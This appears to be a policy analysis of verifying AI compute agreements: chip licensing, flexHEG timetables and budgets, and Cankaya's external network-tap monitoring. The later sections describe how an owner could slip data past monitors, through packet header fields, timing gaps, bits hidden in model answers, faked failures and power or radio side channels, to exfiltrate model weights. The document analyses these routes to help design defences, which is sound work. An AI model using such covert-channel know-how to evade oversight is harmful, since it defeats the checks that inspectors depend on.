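Location checks do not authorise workloads, so a chip in a permitted country can pass every check while it trains a model that a treaty would forbid, or while a customer in a forbidden country rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed remote rental in an interim rule of 16 November 2026. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule came during a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad that they could not legally import, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).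 The licences cover the shipping of a chip and have no effect on its circuits once it has arrived.

Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 he was already proposing chips that would not start without a proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. That would put something close to the operating licence into American law, with one government controlling the keys. As described, the bill would still let licensed owners run whatever they liked.

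## Cost, timetable and measurement from outside the chip

Even if Congress passed Foster's bill in 2027, it would take years before most accelerators in use were designed to check a licence. Manufacturers would have to redesign their chips, and the new chips would then have to outnumber the old ones.

### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building a guarantee processor into all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but some sources put a major architectural change at three years. After that, the older chips have to lose their importance. Petrie and Aarne rely here on the research institute Epoch AI, whose data suggest that a generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The total is therefore:

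1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the least

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the most

The timetable starts when a manufacturer begins serious work on the change, and none appears to have announced that it has. If one began in January 2027, the timetable would end between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate by Aarne and others of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

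The time for old chips to lose importance depends on how fast the total stock grows. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. If every chip sold after the launch has the mechanism, and owners keep all their old ones, the old chips' share of computing power after t months is:

share = 2^(−t/10)

This gives 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. The table shows how long it would take to reach the same shares at other growth rates.

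| Installed computing power doubles every | Time for old chips to lose importance | Total with one to four years of design |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1.6–2.3 years | 2.6–6.3 years |
| 10 months | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| 15 months | 4.1–5.9 years | 5.1–9.9 years |
| 20 months | 5.4–7.8 years | 6.4–11.8 years |

The published range uses data from early 2025, but a newer count of installed chips would change it only if the growth rate had changed. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of all electricity. Replacement would also take longer if manufacturers kept selling old designs after the launch, and less time if owners scrapped old chips early. The Epoch data cover only Nvidia, so they don't show how quickly other manufacturers' chips would be replaced.

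Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and later AI development might use the same hardware. By their figures, redesigned chips could not have displaced chips without flexHEG before the end of 2028, even if work had begun when their report appeared in April 2025. The 2027 target therefore depended on firmware or retrofitted parts, which they thought could be in use within two to four years if they proved easy to integrate.

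### The proposed research programme

Petrie and Aarne set out a programme for an organisation that does not make accelerators. The programme would cost $10 million to $100 million and consist of four projects, followed by work to combine the results.

| Project | Main result | Person-years |
|---|---|---:|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested design using existing seals, locks and cameras | 2–10 |
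| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network controllers, and an open design that manufacturers can build into their own chips | 12–44 |
| Accurate compute graph | A language for describing workloads, checks on each operation, and tools to translate existing kernels | about 24 |
| Automatic rule checking | Programs that decide whether a recorded workload meets a rule | at least 14 |

The estimates total 52 to 92 person-years, counting the open-ended ones at their minimum. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, salaries and overheads would cost $16–28 million, so the bottom of the budget range looks too low. The total also excludes the final integration, for which Petrie and Aarne give no figure, and the cost of manufacturing test chips.

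Each project needs results from an earlier one, but the teams could do much of the work in parallel. For example, work on the rule checkers could start with PyTorch graphs while other teams developed the new language. If recording complete compute graphs proved too hard, the programme could fall back on automatic scanning and keep the same processor and enclosure.

IFP proposes a smaller effort of about $30 million over three years. A government agency could run it in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency, with several teams competing, or a single non-profit organisation could do the work to fixed deadlines. At the same assumed salary, $30 million would pay for 100 person-years and almost nothing else. The goal is correspondingly modest, which is to demonstrate a mature prototype and leave the finished product to industry.

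Data centre owners would then have to buy the hardware. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For an accelerator that costs $40,000 including its share of the server, 1 to 2 per cent is $400 to $800, which would have to cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure and any extra maintenance. That might be enough for seals and cameras, but probably not for a self-destructing enclosure with its own battery and cooling.

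### Funding so far and the missed dates

The public funding calls are much smaller than these budgets. In *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to award $1 million to $4 million in grants by the end of that year. It wanted prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay more for faster results. The top of that range is 40 per cent of the smallest budget that Petrie and Aarne propose. The fund may have paid out a different amount.

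ARIA paid for the three-part flexHEG report. Longview Philanthropy, a second funder, invited work on location checks and offline licensing, among other things, in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*.

The August 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It measured progress in technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for a system in routine use. The memo rated the necessary parts between 2 and 6, and called for all of them to reach at least 7, the level of a prototype working in its real environment.

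That did not happen, at least in public. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated on-chip metering at TRL 2 to 3, meaning it was technically plausible but had no working prototype. By early December 2026, several components existed separately, including El-Hadedy's FPGA gate, the power-measuring prototype and enclosures without published test results. Nobody appears to have shown a guarantee processor, an interlock and a secure enclosure working together on a data-centre accelerator.

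The memo's prediction was conditional on "a consolidated R&D effort", and a few million dollars divided among separate grants hardly amounts to one. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about whether the technology is feasible. It does make the 2027 target less likely to be met, because a complete system would have to go from separate parts to mass production in about a year. Expectations have already fallen. The memo's goal was TRL 7 within 17 months, whereas IFP hopes for TRL 5 or 6 after an initial period of funded research.

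### What customers would pay for

Private demand could cover part of the cost. AI developers want to protect their model weights from theft, cloud companies want to prove that nobody has altered a customer's job, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. IFP compares the current situation to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. Sellers learned to wind odometers back, and the secure enclosure matters because it guards against similar tampering. IFP also expects the hardware to help exporters, because a country could sell its chips more widely if its models ran only on chips whose use it could verify.

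Petrie and Aarne prioritise seals in their programme because they expect companies to develop tamper-responsive enclosures anyway, to protect model weights.

However, erasing keys is enough to protect weights, so a developer has no reason to pay for an enclosure that destroys the chip or a processor that can stop the developer's own training runs. A developer can also choose a supplier it trusts, whereas a treaty needs a design that rival states can inspect. Exporters mostly want to know where a chip is, which Nvidia's software already estimates without a guarantee processor. Buyers may therefore pay for better enclosures and confidential computing, but probably not for compute graphs, automatic rule checks or shared control of the keys. IFP likewise argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the whole system in time, and calls for public funding.

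### Leaving the chips alone

Some researchers would rather leave the accelerators unchanged. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya recommends giving much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. He notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He proposes instead to monitor the cables of a guarded data centre with devices made from existing parts. He wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent.

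In Cankaya's design, a request to a language model leaves evidence that an inspector can check later:

1. The request enters a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, through a monitored cable. The answer leaves the same way, and the pod has no other connection to the outside.
2. A tap on the cable hashes the passing data in small groups of packets, without interpreting them, and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy to check.
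3. The owner keeps the readable data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. At any later time, the inspector chooses hashes at random. The owner enters the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
5. Three small clusters in that room check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation. The owner trusts one of them, the inspector another, and a third party the last. Each then judges whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was an approved one, and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.
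6. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. It might contain only the hashes that passed.

An owner that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied, but a software fault or a random memory error could also be the cause. States would need to agree in advance how to investigate such cases, because false accusations could make a treaty collapse, and a cheat could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

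The auditing room can use fast, untrusted accelerators. A small, simple device gives the accelerator a job's inputs but withholds the answer the owner claimed, so a sabotaged accelerator cannot just copy it. The device then compares the two answers.

Cankaya also suggests testing what a server holds in its memory. An inspector could fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server that had kept some memory free for a hidden job would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. That takes one to two microseconds over a fast network, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference between servers. Filling a pod's main memory would also interrupt work for tens of minutes, and filling its storage drives would take hours.

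The working paper is a draft that includes a request for corrections, and it reports no tests of the complete system. Many of the system's parts have long been used commercially for other purposes. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, described earlier, applies the same method at the edge of a whole data centre. Their paper explains how a dishonest owner might hide messages in ordinary traffic. The sender can freely set some header fields in every network packet, such as a port number, so choosing between two port numbers can send one secret bit.

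The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides contribute to. Each side commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The gateway then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

The owner has to store everything the gateway hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the amount for 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that each token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of surrounding text:

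100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

A year of this comes to 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, or €225 per accelerator. The estimate leaves out servers, electricity and backup copies, but it is based on a very wasteful data format, and compression could greatly reduce the total. Storage therefore seems unlikely to make the scheme unaffordable.

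An inspector could guess the text behind a hash, as with short questions in a batch, because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of only about 200,000. To make guessing harder, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens into each packet or hashing perhaps 100 packets together.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only as a program, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single fast link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with a reprogrammed network switch, so the required speed is probably achievable. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

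### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When an inspector reruns a job and tolerates small rounding differences, an owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 accelerators at 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

At that rate, a secretly trained one-terabyte model could leave the building in 2.3 days. Exact recomputation would close most of this gap, so research on repeatable arithmetic is essential to monitoring from outside. Faked hardware failures could leak far less data. A cluster of that size might have 96 real failures a day, and the point at which each cuts off an answer could convey about 13 bits, or about 1,200 bits a day.

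An owner could also bypass the cables with radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would stop an owner from copying a model out, since sending one terabyte at one kilobit per second would take about 250 years. But one kilobit per second is still 10.8 megabytes a day, about as much text as 18 long books, so an owner who secretly ran a forbidden model could ask it questions and receive the replies. The inspector therefore also has to account for what the accelerators are doing.

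Training is harder to monitor than inference because the accelerators exchange far more data than a tap can easily record. The inspector could monitor only the data entering and leaving the entire training cluster, or sample the internal optical links at random. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work on links that fast.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. With one, the owner could show that a known program produced an answer without revealing the model or the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 random checks would take 28 A100s a day, which is affordable. But frontier models are much larger, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic that does not exactly match an accelerator's rounding.

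### Six layers of verification

Both approaches can be combined with other checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper led by RAND researchers, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing. It draws on 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Shows most about what the chip does | Distrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
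| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned parts beside the chip |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
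| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Hard for others to verify |

The paper counts flexHEG as a kind of network tap, because an interlock also reads the traffic between accelerators. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself once states had fully developed it. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get round all three technical layers for now, and only the three layers that rely on people could start soon. That is a strong reason to set up whistleblower programmes without waiting for new hardware.

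### Choosing between the routes

| | Processor built into new chips | Retrofitted processor or firmware | Monitoring from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 3.7–7.9 years | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Weeks or months to install is the goal; development comes first |
| Trust in chips | All parties must trust the guarantee processor | The same, plus a manufacturer's firmware in some versions | Each party trusts only its own devices |
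| Privacy | Data can stay on the device | Data can stay on the device | Samples enter an auditing room that contains the inspector's hardware |
| Physical security | Secure enclosure | Secure enclosure | Guards, cameras and inspections of the whole site |
| Can it stop a job? | Yes | Yes, if it controls the data path or the firmware | Not as designed |

Monitoring from outside the chip avoids the guarantee processor's hardest problem, which is proving to a rival that a complex chip contains nothing hidden. But it puts the inspector's programmable hardware in the same room as the owner's weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from that room could matter. A device can leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

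The other main difference is that outside monitoring can detect a forbidden training run but not block it. Like a tamper-evident seal, it works best against an owner who has to keep cheating secret. Other states still have time to respond if the taps and guards have kept the model inside the building. For an agreement that relies on detection, outside monitoring looks like the better investment over the next few years. To block a job before it starts, an authoriser has to control the firmware, the data path or the chip itself.

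### Chips already sold

A firmware licence, a retrofitted processor or a monitored cable can bring existing accelerators under control only if their owners cooperate. The other old chips will make up a falling share of the world's computing power, but that does not make them harmless. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years concerns when old chips stop being competitive at the frontier, whereas a rule may set a fixed limit. Suppose someone hid 10,000 H100s that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in:

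10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A training run on existing chips would take just as long in 2034 as in 2026 if the chips still worked, and better algorithms would by then make the resulting model more capable. Rules on new chips would therefore have to come with a register of old ones, a programme to buy them back, or a requirement to keep them in monitored buildings until they wear out.

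Taps and gateways cannot monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about, and Cankaya and colleagues' proposal does not cover undeclared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests looking for them by their electricity use and their heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, the hidden cluster in the example would draw 14 megawatts. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone, and no published study has measured how often such a search would raise a false alarm.
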